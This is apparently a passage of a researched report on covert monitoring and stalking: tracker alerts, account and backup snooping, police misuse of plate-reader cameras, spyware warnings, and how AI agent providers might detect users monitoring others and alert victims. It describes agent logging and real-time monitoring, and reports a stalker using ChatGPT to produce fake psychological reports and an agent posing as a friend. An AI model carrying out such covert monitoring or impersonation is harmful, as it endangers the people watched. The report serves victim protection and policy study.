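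Delano and colleagues reply that nobody should ever be able to switch off alerts. Accountability also depends on trustworthy evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that none of the four big networks can guarantee that a phone reporting a tag was ever near it. Somebody could therefore fake reports to make an honest owner look like a stalker. A court would need more than a tag's recorded positions to be sure who had followed whom.

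The current delay before an alert helps theft victims, even if Apple introduced it to limit false alarms. The owner of a stolen bicycle has at least half an hour to follow it, but a stalker has just as long to follow a person. Earlier alerts would leave both with less time. That tradeoff seems reasonable, because people can often replace a bicycle, while a woman in hiding may have to move again if her former partner finds her address.

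### A common standard, still unfinished

If every brand followed one standard, a phone could recognise any tag, and switching brands wouldn't help a stalker avoid alerts. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult) Internet Drafts*, also calls for ways to detect tags that break the rules and exclude them from finding networks. This covers older tags that their makers can't update. Under the charter, the group must also keep changes to tag hardware to a minimum, which could make it harder to require a speaker check.

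The group's technical drafts have expired. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024) sets out how tags and phones should communicate. Its last listed revision dates from November 2024, and it expired in May 2025, as did the draft by Fossaceca and Rescorla. The group's charter also requires it to gather experience from working implementations before it can publish a finished protocol.

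Apple and Google have meanwhile continued to update their own proposal outside the group. The IETF published a new version in June 2026, which expires on 27 December. The document is informational, so tag makers do not have to follow it.

The two companies adopted the most visible part of the plan, joint alerts, in 2024. Someone who finds an AirTag can also get part of its owner's phone number or email address from Apple. Kumar and colleagues report that Tile can still detect only its own tags, and that the user must start its scan by hand and keep moving for about ten minutes. They know of no way for someone who finds a Samsung tag to learn who owns it.

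The deeper repairs have not reached the market. Kumar and colleagues searched for announcements from the four companies and found no sign that any had substantially changed its network's design since researchers published their attacks. They did not retest every network, so they could have missed an unannounced change. Even a finished standard would be voluntary. Delano and colleagues encourage makers of GPS trackers to add a Bluetooth signal that phones can detect, but a seller whose customers want a hidden tracker has little reason to do so.

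## Monitoring that leaves nothing on the person's phone

A phone can warn about a tag only if it picks up the tag's signal, and a scanner can find stalkerware only if the app is on the phone. Neither helps a woman whose former partner reads her email on his own laptop. The laptop connects directly to the email company's servers, which record the sign-in, so even a perfect scan of her phone would find nothing.

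Off-device collection is monitoring through accounts, backups, vehicles or outside records, with nothing installed on the monitored person's phone. It usually leaves a trace, often a detailed one, in records kept by a company or agency. Only that company or agency can detect the monitoring and send a warning.

### Where the traces are

| Form of monitoring | What the monitoring person can learn | Where a trace remains |
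|---|---|---|
| Cloud backups and shared accounts | Email, photos, contacts, sometimes messages and location | The company's record of sign-ins |
| Messaging account linked to a second device | Copies of messages | The messaging service's list of linked devices |
| The person's own tag, read through their account | Where their keys, bag or car are | The tag company's account records |
| GPS tracker with its own mobile connection | Where a car is | The tracker itself, and the records of its seller and mobile network |
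| Connected car | Where the car is and has been | The car maker's records |
| Database searched by an insider or investigator | Past sightings of a car, home addresses | The log of searches |

Abusers mostly target email and social media accounts, according to *Computer Misuse as a Facilitator of Domestic Abuse* (Sugiura, Button and colleagues, 2021), a study for the British Home Office. The researchers collected 146 cases from news reports and interviewed 21 providers of domestic abuse services. In a couple of the cases, abusers had hired experts to break into accounts, but most needed no such help. Couples share passwords, or devices that stay signed in. One man pressed his partner's thumb to her phone while she slept so he could get into her accounts. News reports favour unusual cases, so the study is a better guide to the range of methods than to how common each one is.

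A phone regularly sends a backup, which is a copy of much of its contents, to a company's servers. Someone who can sign in to the account may be able to read the backup from anywhere. The phone sends the same backup whether or not a second person reads it, so a scanner would detect nothing unusual in the phone's behaviour.

Accounts that people don't associate with their location can also reveal where they live. One support worker told Sugiura and colleagues about a woman whose former partner found her address by signing in to her account with the food-delivery service Just Eat. She had not thought to change that password. Turning off the location settings on her phone would not have stopped him.

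Messaging services such as WhatsApp let people link a computer or another phone to their account. The linked device gets its own copies of messages from the service, so someone using it to monitor the account doesn't need to keep going back to the monitored person's phone. A scanner that checks the phone finds only an ordinary messaging app. The app's settings list the linked devices, but the monitored person would discover the monitoring there only if they thought to open the list and recognised that one of the devices wasn't theirs.

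A person's own tags can also reveal their location. Their phone would not normally warn them about the tag on their own keys, even if somebody else is looking up its position. Delano and colleagues recommend that companies show as little as possible on the web page linked to a tag's account and offer sign-in checks beyond a password. These checks make it harder to get into the account remotely but do less to stop someone who can pick up the person's phone.

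A GPS tracker with its own mobile connection doesn't emit a tag signal that a phone could detect, so the driver has to search the car or pay a mechanic to do it. Many newer cars also use a built-in mobile connection to report their position to the manufacturer, which shows it in an app to whoever holds the account. A mechanic would find nothing added to the car, because this tracking uses factory-fitted equipment. If a husband set up the account when he bought the car, he may still be able to see where it is after his wife has moved out and taken it with her.

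Other people can use their jobs to look up someone's movements. In 2013, officials at the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, admitted that some employees had used its systems to spy on romantic partners (Mithani, 2026, *Flock is just the latest example of using surveillance to stalk women*). Private investigators can buy access to commercial databases of addresses and vehicle records. The best-documented recent cases, though, involve American police officers and cameras that read number plates.

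### A police chief and about 600 searches

Marci Bakely, who lives in Jefferson, Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend knew when she was buying groceries, seeing a doctor or on a date. He was the police chief of a town 15 miles away, and he sometimes texted her about these trips within minutes. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that she put up three cameras around her home, checked her walls with a hidden-camera detector and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. In July 2024, after she pressed him, he told her he had used a "Flock camera".

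Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates. The company told The Washington Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 American communities, and that they record 20 billion plate scans a month. Police officers can search for a plate number without a warrant and see where and when cameras photographed the car. They can also ask to be notified whenever a camera photographs a particular car.

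The chief told Bakely that he had looked her up once and would not do it again. The logs show about 600 searches for her plate and her teenage daughter's. He searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 am.

Each search had left a record, so the first step of an alert, the trace, had worked. But Bakely could not see the records while the searches were going on, and she did not feel safe asking the police force he led. In August 2025 she applied for a restraining order. A judge called his conduct "concerning" but refused the order because she had no evidence of current stalking. State investigators arrested him three months later on charges that included stalking. He died in April 2026, before a trial.

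### How many officers

Published counts of such cases differ widely, mainly because they cover different kinds of misuse at different dates. *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes* (Hymer, June 2026) reported at least 18 recent cases. The figure came from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, and it covered only people who had allegedly tracked romantic interests.

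In August, The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers across every kind of unauthorised use. In 26 of the cases, police or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. Those 26 cases are the ones to compare with the Institute's 18. The true number may be higher, because in some of the other cases the authorities had not said whom the officer was looking for. The newspaper drew partly on cases the Institute had compiled, so the two counts overlap.

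The list behind the figure of 18, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), had grown to 92 entries by late November, a few of them about dispatchers and other civilian staff. At least 36 of the added cases are dated before June 2026, so much of the growth came from finding older misuse. The institute's separate list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), reached 279 incidents in the autumn, but it also includes errors in which cameras led police to stop innocent drivers.

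None of these figures shows how common the misuse is. Flock says it has 140,000 active users, and 46 of the newspaper's 50 cases involved its system, or about one user in 3,000. One of Flock's investors called the number "infinitesimally small". But it includes only people who were caught, and there are good reasons to think many escape notice.

### How the searches came to light

According to the Institute for Justice, most of the cases surfaced because a victim went to the police, usually with a wider complaint of stalking. Only a few began with an internal investigation. That may be changing, since the November list attributes six cases to a department's own audit and five to journalists. Most entries don't include what prompted the investigation.

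The victims often had grounds to complain because the officer had told them what he knew. One officer in Florida showed his girlfriend videos of her car, and another in Pennsylvania sent his wife a screenshot of her plate in the search results. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Washington Post that an abuser's goal is to seem "omniscient and omnipotent". An officer with that goal has to reveal something, but one who only wants to know where a woman goes can keep quiet and is much less likely to appear in any of the counts.

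An officer in Lufkin, Texas, kept quiet, and his victims did not know he was tracking them. According to USA Today's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison*, he made more than 25,000 improper searches from July 2024 onwards. He looked up one plate an average of 20 times a day for three months. The police department had audited its officers' searches only as a whole, and his did not stand out. It began investigating him in August 2026, after a reporter who had analysed the logs asked about him. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years.

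He had already stopped misusing Flock in December 2025, when officers in the department learned that the public could obtain their search histories. But he kept searching two other police databases for personal reasons until June 2026. The prospect of exposure deterred him from misusing Flock, but he apparently felt safer in the other systems. The same displacement to other tools followed Google's ban on stalkerware, though his is a single case.

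The public could check the logs largely because some police departments had mistakenly released them without removing the plate numbers, including those searched by other departments across the country, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. The website HaveIBeenFlocked used the logs to build a lookup tool with more than 2.3 million plates. A Milwaukee driver used such a site and found that a police officer who was dating the driver's former partner had searched for the driver's plate 55 times. Investigators then found that the officer had searched for the former partner's plate 124 times, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026).

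HaveIBeenFlocked has come closer than any other tool to giving drivers an alert, but it worked only for people who already thought to check. The site describes its data as incomplete and often redacted. The released logs also contained active police investigations, so a suspect could have used the site as easily as a stalking victim. In December 2025 Flock began hiding most officers' names, plate numbers and reasons for searching. Urban Milwaukee notes that the Milwaukee searches would stay hidden if they happened today.

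### Warnings that go to the police

Flock's answer is to warn police supervisors. In April 2026 it introduced Audit Assistance, which looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for the same car or searches by off-duty officers. In August, Flock's chief executive announced stricter rules in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Under these rules, all police customers will have to use Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Flock will also suspend users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them, and officers will have to enter a case code for each search except in emergencies. The announcement does not mention telling the driver.

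In Shively, Kentucky, the feature flagged an officer on a Monday, and he was in custody by Tuesday. By then, investigators say, he had made 2,048 searches for two cars belonging to his child's mother. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* reports that 241 of the searches took place while she had a protection order against him. He had recorded them as a drugs investigation. The case is good evidence that the feature can catch a heavy user, though late. Occasional searches for one car look much more like ordinary police work. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that arrests can't show what share of offenders the feature catches, because nobody knows how many offenders there are.

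The reasons officers give for their searches do little to help distinguish misuse from legitimate police work. According to the Institute for Justice, three short entries accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years in Norfolk, Virginia, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anybody noticing. Requiring a case code should make lying harder if somebody checks the codes against real cases.

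A warning to the police can also reach the wrong person. Bakely's former boyfriend was the chief. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, and who later admitted putting a GPS tracker on the car of someone he was monitoring. In Orange City, Florida, a colleague saw an officer looking up his own girlfriend's car and correctly recognized it as misuse, but warned the officer himself, telling him to stop because he could get into trouble. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* quotes a police affidavit in which the officer replied that he knew and would stop.

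Log entries don't always identify the person behind the monitoring either. San Jose police fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In such a case, the log shows an officer with no personal connection to the victim.

Warning drivers directly would avoid some of these problems but create others. An immediate notice would tip off real suspects, so police would want to delay it, perhaps by months. Flock's cameras also record only the plate, not the driver's name. Police could look up the registered owner, but if a couple's car is in the husband's name, a letter about searches for his wife's movements would go to him.

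### Notices about logins, linked devices and shared locations

Online services can alert a monitored person more easily than a camera company can, because they have an account for that person and a way to contact them. Many send a notice when somebody signs in from an unrecognized device. Messaging services can do the same when somebody links a second device, and location services can remind people who can see their location.

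A login notice works best against an outsider who has stolen or guessed a password, such as a former partner who lives elsewhere. It is much less likely to expose a partner at home, who may never trigger one. He can use the family tablet, which has been signed in for years, or a joint account that he has every right to open. If he signs in on his own laptop, the notice may go to the inbox he has just opened, where he can delete it. The monitored person is more likely to see it if it also appears on a phone that he can't get at.

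Notices about linked devices have the same weakness as Android's permission prompts, because the person doing the monitoring is often holding the phone when they appear. A reminder a few days later would be more likely to reach the phone's owner, unless he regularly checks her phone. If she then unlinks his device, he stops receiving copies of her messages and may realise why.

Reminders about location sharing help someone who switched it on early in a relationship and forgot about it. They don't help when a man signs in as his partner and uses the service for finding her lost phone, because to the company it looks as if she is searching for it herself. Sugiura and colleagues found that abusers often use such services without the victim's knowledge. They also heard of a woman whom a reminder wouldn't have helped because she already knew about the tracker on her phone. She had let her partner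 put it there because he said he needed it to rescue her in an emergency.

All these notices go to the account holder, who on a family plan may be the person doing the monitoring. If a husband holds the account for his wife's car or phone, the service doesn't warn her when he uses the account, but it may warn him if she signs in to find out what he can see.

### Warnings to targets of state-grade spyware

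Apple, Google and WhatsApp also warn people about a much rarer danger, spyware that can secretly take over a phone. Firms such as NSO Group, Paragon and Cytrox sell it, often only to governments. Apple calls it mercenary spyware and says the targets are often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Unlike the other monitoring in this section, it puts something on the phone if the attack succeeds. But it is built to evade ordinary scans, so the warning usually has to come from a company that has detected the attack some other way.

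Apple says it bases its notifications solely on its own investigations and information about threats. It calls them "high-confidence alerts" that an attacker has singled out the recipient, but acknowledges that it can never be certain. WhatsApp can look for attacks that pass through its own service. In 2019 it discovered that NSO Group's spyware was reaching phones through WhatsApp's calling feature, and it messaged about 1,400 users. In early 2025 it warned roughly 90 people targeted with Paragon's spyware. Google has warned account holders about government-backed attacks since 2012.

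The companies know whom to contact because the attack is aimed at someone's account or device. WhatsApp can message the targeted account. Apple sends an email and an iMessage to the addresses and phone numbers registered to the person's Apple Account, according to Access Now, a digital-rights group that runs a helpline for people who receive these warnings. Apple also shows a banner when the person signs in to the account's web page. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends checking for the banner, since a fraudster could imitate the email. A genuine notification never asks the recipient to open a link, install anything or give a password.

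Apple won't say what triggers its spyware notifications, because attackers could use the information to avoid detection. Google sends its warnings in batches rather than as soon as it detects an attack, so that attackers can't use the timing to work out what it detected. Makers of tracker alerts can keep much less secret, because anyone can carry a tag and an iPhone around and time the alert, as several research teams have done. A spyware attacker can't so easily tell which part of an attack Apple detected.

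The secrecy also limits what recipients learn. According to Access Now, they can't tell from Apple's notification whether the attack succeeded or who was behind it. Access Now compares the notification to a fire alarm, after which people still need the fire brigade. A journalist can take the phone to the helpline for analysis. Waiting to send warnings in batches also gives spyware that is already on the phone more time to collect data.

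Sending the warning by several routes helps if the attacker controls only one phone, because the recipient can still see the email or the banner on another device. It helps much less if the attacker, or anyone else who wants to hide the warning, controls the account. A husband who set up his wife's Apple Account with his own email address would get the email. If he also knew the password, he could read the banner, and he could delete the message from any device of hers he could unlock. Few people face both a government's spyware and a partner who controls their accounts, but the same weakness affects every notice that relies on an account's contact details, because a company generally treats whoever has the password and the recovery phone as the account's owner.

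## What an AI agent's provider could see, and whom it could warn

Like a camera company or an email service, the company that runs an AI agent has detailed records that the monitored person can't see. Its records are more revealing, because a user has to explain what he wants before the agent can do it, whereas a police officer searching camera records can enter a meaningless reason. If a man asks for a report every evening on where his former wife has been, the provider has the request in his own words.

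A provider alert would use those records. It is a warning that the provider's own systems send to the monitored person, outside the conversation with the user.

### Three tasks and the records they leave

Suppose three people each give an agent a task. One wants a daily summary of a former partner's public posts. Another shares an email account with a partner and wants to know what arrives in it. The third is a manager who wants a weekly report on an employee's messages and working hours. Details vary between companies, but the records would look roughly like this:

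| Task | What the provider's servers record | What the website or account records | What the monitored person could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily summary of a former partner's posts | The request, the name or profile, the schedule, each page the agent opens and each summary | Visits to a public page, perhaps from a signed-in account | Usually nothing; on some services, a list of viewers |
| Reading a shared email account | The request, the agent's permission to enter the account, the messages it opens and what it reports | A sign-in or a newly connected app, with the time | A login notice, an unfamiliar app in the settings, or new messages already marked as read |
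| Weekly report on an employee | The request, the files and messages the agent reads, the finished report | Access to work systems, in a log the employer controls | Nothing, unless the employer tells staff |

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the provider sees much more than anyone else because, by default, all of the agent's inputs and actions pass through the provider's systems, while a website or tool receives only the requests meant for it. To the site that hosts the former partner's posts, the agent's visit is one page view among millions. If the agent works inside the user's own browser, the site may not be able to tell that an agent was involved.

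The monitored person is least able to detect the monitoring, because people normally can't tell who reads their public posts, whether the reader is a person or an agent. The agent mainly removes the effort. Someone who would tire of checking a former partner's profile after a few weeks can have an agent do it for years.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to find out where, why and by whom agents are used. They had many harms in mind, from financial scams to runaway trading, and did not design the measures for stalking victims. But a provider alert would need at least one of these measures.

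An agent identifier is a marker attached to something the agent does, such as an extra line in its request to a website. It shows that an agent is acting, and can also show which agent, for whom and with what goal. Whoever designs the identifier must decide which actions carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. For a monitored person, who can see it matters most. If an email service received an identifier with each sign-in, the service could tell the account holder that an agent had opened the inbox. With the public posts, the identifier would reach only the website, because the former partner takes no part in the exchange.

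In real-time monitoring, software checks what the agent is doing as it happens, so the provider can stop the agent without having to keep a record. Chan and colleagues think this works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, because the software has to decide at once. A single request to read somebody's profile breaks no clear rule. Daily requests over three months are more suspicious, but the software can recognise the pattern only if it can look back at earlier requests.

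Activity logs make this possible. They record the agent's inputs and outputs, and investigators can use them to connect an action to a user's choices. Logs also create the greatest privacy risk. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies already offered business customers agreements to keep no logs, or to keep them only briefly (72 hours in Google's case), while still checking for abuse in real time. Of the three examples, such an agreement would matter most to the employee, because the employer is the business customer.

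Together, these measures make the first two steps of a provider alert, trace and sensing, much stronger than in a tracker alert. A phone must travel with a tag for a while before it can class the tag as suspect, but a provider could flag the request about the former wife as soon as the user made it, unless he disguised its purpose. However, none of the three measures includes notifying the person being monitored. In the proposal, a provider that flags something can intervene on the agent and may inform "relevant authorities".

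Sensing also intrudes on users' privacy, because the provider has to examine every user's requests to find the few who are monitoring somebody. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, since one company handles everything an agent does, and that governments or providers could abuse this. They suggest giving each party the least detailed information that serves its purpose.

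### The same request from a parent and a partner

A mother might ask an agent to read her 12-year-old's messages each night and tell her about any contact with adult strangers, while a man might ask it to check his girlfriend's messages each night for contact with other men. The agent would sign in, read and summarise in the same way for both. The wording of the man's request shows that he is monitoring his girlfriend, but if both users asked only for "a summary of new messages", the provider would have little evidence of the difference beyond the content of the messages.

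Providers' rules depend on facts that their records may not contain. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using agents to monitor or track others' online activities, behaviour or movements "without notification or consent". A manager therefore seems to comply if they have told the employee about the weekly report, but breaks the rule if they haven't, though the agent does the same work in both cases. Anthropic's wording also varies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes an Anthropic rule against tracking someone's location, emotional state or communication "without their consent", so under that version telling the employee would not be enough.

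Unlike a stalkerware scanner, a provider can at least ask the user whether the other person knows, but a controlling partner can simply lie.

The hardest case for the provider is a user who is herself in danger. A woman who has fled a violent husband may ask an agent to read his public posts every day and warn her if he mentions her new town. The provider's logs would show her secretly monitoring a former partner, and a warning to him would reveal that she is afraid and still follows what he does. *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, reports that survivors of abuse may ask chatbots "deeply personal and safety-sensitive questions" in the belief that the conversations are private. The network was objecting to a court order that made OpenAI preserve even deleted chats. Its concern applies more strongly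 to a system that might contact the person those chats describe.

Researchers doubt that software can reliably judge intent, even in cases of violence. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a fictional murder from somebody planning a real one, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. He argues that a provider can identify a credible threat only from patterns across several sessions. For covert monitoring, even those patterns may not be enough, since the mother and the boyfriend would both ask every night. In the same article, Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University warns that monitoring tools may flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in the tools' training data.

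### A worked example with invented numbers

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one user would send many false alerts, because few users are monitoring anybody. Suppose, in an invented example, that a provider has 10 million users and 5,000 of them use an agent for covert monitoring. Its detector catches 90% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

1. Of the 5,000 who are monitoring covertly, the detector flags 90%, or 4,500.
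2. Of the other 9,995,000, it flags 0.1%, or about 9,995.
3. The provider would send 14,495 alerts, of which 4,500 (31%) would be right.

In general, if there are u users, m of them monitor covertly, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alerts that are right is:

(m × d) / (m × d + (u − m) × f)

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

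| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| The detector catches all 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,995 | 33% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 82% |
| Only 500 people monitor covertly | 450 | about 10,000 | 4% |

Cutting wrong flags by 90% greatly improves the result, but catching every case hardly helps. A provider would therefore do better to alert people only about the clearest cases, even if it missed many others.

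The provider could also have staff read each flagged case before sending an alert. If reviewers threw out nine in ten of the false alerts and kept nine in ten of the true ones, about 80% of the alerts sent would be right. Reviewers would probably do worse than that with this kind of abuse, because they would read the same records as the software, and those records often don't show whether the other person knows about the monitoring.

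A false alert from an AI agent's provider would be hard for the recipient to check. Someone who gets a false tracker alert can search the car and find the tracker on a passenger's keys, but someone told that an unnamed person may be using an AI agent to monitor them has nothing to search for. They might change their passwords, accuse the wrong person or move out of their home. A false alert would also harm the user by disclosing a private request to the person it was about. If a father asked an agent how his adult son was coping after a divorce, using the son's public posts, an alert could permanently damage their relationship. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer might present a false alert as proof that the other parent is a stalker.

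### Finding the person and a safe address

One advantage of tracker alerts is that the phone detecting a planted tag is nearly always with the person being tracked, so Apple and Google can warn that person without knowing who they are. Companies that warn targets of spyware know which account or device the attacker chose, so they also know where to send the warning.

A provider may know the person being monitored only by a first name, a profile picture or the words "my ex". To warn that person, it would have to identify them and find a way to contact them, which would mean collecting personal information about someone who may never have used its services. If it contacted the wrong person, it would frighten a stranger and reveal the user's request to them. An address in the user's files could be out of date or belong to an account that the user reads.

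There are several ways to avoid some of this.

| Route | Where it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own account with the provider | The person uses the same provider, and the records identify them reliably | Many people have no such account, and a partner may read it |
| The platform on which the agent acted | The agent entered the person's account or visited their profile | The platform needs to hear from the provider or receive an identifier |
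| A label on messages the agent sends | The agent writes to the monitored person | An agent that only reads sends no message |
| A victim-support body | A small number of serious cases | The body also has to find the person, and its staff have limited time |
| Refusal instead of an alert | Any request the provider recognises | The person never learns that somebody tried |

When an agent enters somebody's account, the platform is best placed to warn the account holder. An email service already knows how to contact that person, so the agent's provider wouldn't need their address. The provider would only have to identify the agent when it signs in, and the service could then mention the agent in the login notice it may already send. A partner who shares the inbox could still delete that notice. A platform could also tell people that an agent was reading their public profile daily, but celebrities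 and job-seekers would get so many of these notices that most would ignore them.

A message through the provider's own app has an advantage over email, because a controlling partner who set up the family's email accounts may not know about it. But the provider would have to be sure that the account holder named Anna is the Anna in the user's request, and a shared phone might show the message to both partners.

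Labels help in a narrower set of cases. If an agent poses as an old school friend to find out where a woman works, a label that the provider attaches to every message would show her that an AI wrote it. Unlike model disclosure, in which the agent itself states during its task that it is acting or for whom, a label would not depend on the agent's cooperation. Chan and colleagues point out that regulators could require agents to identify themselves to humans, but that determined users can easily remove some markers, such as the watermarks in generated images. Even an intact label wouldn't show her that the sender was collecting information about her.

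A victim-support body could find out whether the monitored person still lives with whoever is monitoring them before telling them anything, which no automated message can do. TechCentral.ie mentions proposals for independent bodies that would assess threats and manage data sharing between AI companies and the police. A similar body could receive cases of covert monitoring. It could not handle 14,495 referrals of which two thirds were wrong, so the provider would have to pass on only the most serious cases.

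A provider that refuses the request doesn't need to find the monitored person's address, and a mistake does much less harm. The worried mother is annoyed and reads the messages herself, but nobody receives a frightening notice. Refusal is also less likely to provoke an abuser against the monitored person, because it gives him no reason to think that she has found out. But she learns nothing, and he may turn to another agent. Refusal still seems better for most requests that a provider finds suspicious but can't be sure about, and alerts seem best kept for cases where the evidence is strong and the provider can deliver them safely.

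The recipient of an alert has to be able to act on it. A woman can open a new account on a device her partner doesn't use if an agent has been reading their shared inbox, but if it has been reading her public posts, she can only post less or hide them. In both cases she would want to know who was responsible. If the provider named the user, it might accuse the wrong person, but if it didn't, she could not tell whether the user was a former husband or a curious colleague. As a compromise, the provider could give her a reference number that a court could use to obtain the records, if the provider kept them long enough.

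### What providers did by late 2026

No provider is known to warn the people whom its users monitor. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, so another company could be giving such warnings unnoticed. The way these two companies handle other dangers shows how much of the system needed for such warnings already exists.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with possible violence. Automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff review the flagged material in context. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It tells the police when a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans involve only OpenAI and the user. In some sensitive cases OpenAI contacts someone else,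 and its examples include the police, a teenager's parents and a contact the user has chosen, but not the person the user is targeting.

Collecting information about a former partner without threatening her would probably not meet that standard for telling the police. Anthropic's standard is similarly high. The company says it may share a user's information in an emergency if this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*.

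*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two referrals that Anthropic made to police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He said he had been joking, and as of early September police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Software flagged her messages, a reviewer read them and Anthropic told the police. She now faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), she apparently didn't know employees could read what she wrote.

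The warnings were unusually easy to deliver in both cases, because one threat was against Anthropic's own staff and the other was against a sheriff's office. The company did not have to search for a private person or wonder who else might read the message. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for publishing no threshold for referrals and not saying who decides or how quickly, but does not object to the referrals themselves. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't judge how many serious cases the company decides not to report.

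A high threshold can also have terrible results. OpenAI's safety team had flagged an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Business Today reports that the company did not tell the police because the conversations fell short of its standard for a referral. OpenAI later promised the Canadian government that it would improve its referrals and its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules. Pressure since then has also been mostly about shootings. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports on a coalition of American prosecutors who made that demand in early December.

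OpenAI's notices to parents and chosen contacts come closer to an alert. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an email, text message or phone notification if software and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress, but they don't get access to the conversations. In May 2026 the company began offering a similar feature to adults, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its steps.

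1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained reviewers read the conversation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
5. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but quotes nothing from the chat.

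The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user must supply the contact's email address and can add a phone number. OpenAI says it keeps these details only as long as it needs them to run the feature, with some legal and security exceptions. The sample message warns that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation. The feature is available only on personal accounts, not on the versions that employers and schools buy.

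OpenAI has therefore already built a way to send an outsider a brief warning after human review. It works because the user wants the contact to hear about the danger, supplies the address and gets the contact's agreement beforehand. A user who is covertly monitoring someone doesn't want that person to find out, and any address he supplied would be suspect. Telling the user first gives someone in despair a chance to call a friend, but it would give a stalker time to destroy evidence or confront the person he was watching.

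### A stalking victim who asked OpenAI to warn her

The best-documented stalking case involving a chatbot is a lawsuit that a San Francisco woman, known in court as Jane Doe, filed against OpenAI in April 2026. She asked a court for something very close to a provider alert, although the case did not involve covert monitoring by an agent. Her former boyfriend was harassing her openly and used ChatGPT as a writing tool. The facts that follow are her allegations unless another source is named.

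*Complaint* (2026), written by a woman's lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how her former partner became convinced that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. After she ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports that looked like psychological assessments of her. One gave her an "integrity" score of 26% and him 96%. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

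In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed it. According to Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company rejected his appeal, then reversed that decision the next day and apologised to him for the inconvenience. Doe learned of this only because he had secretly copied her into his emails to OpenAI. In November she reported him to the company as her stalker. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. He was arrested in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. By then he had left her voicemails threatening her safety and sent her family a death threat he had encoded with ChatGPT.

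Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, so the company did not have to find her in order to warn her. It had her name, her account of the harassment and a way to reply. If her account is accurate, OpenAI failed in its judgement and in what it did after she made contact. Her case suggests that a provider could start by letting people report that a user is targeting them and telling them what it finds, which is simpler than searching for unknown victims.

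After a court ordered the man's release in April, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again, warn anyone else his chats identified as a target, and hand over the chats. OpenAI agreed to block the account but refused the rest, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. On 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs within four days. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) mentions no order to warn Doe or anyone else.

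The logs could help her more than a warning alone, since she wanted them to support an application for a protection order. But getting them took a lawsuit, which few stalking victims can afford.

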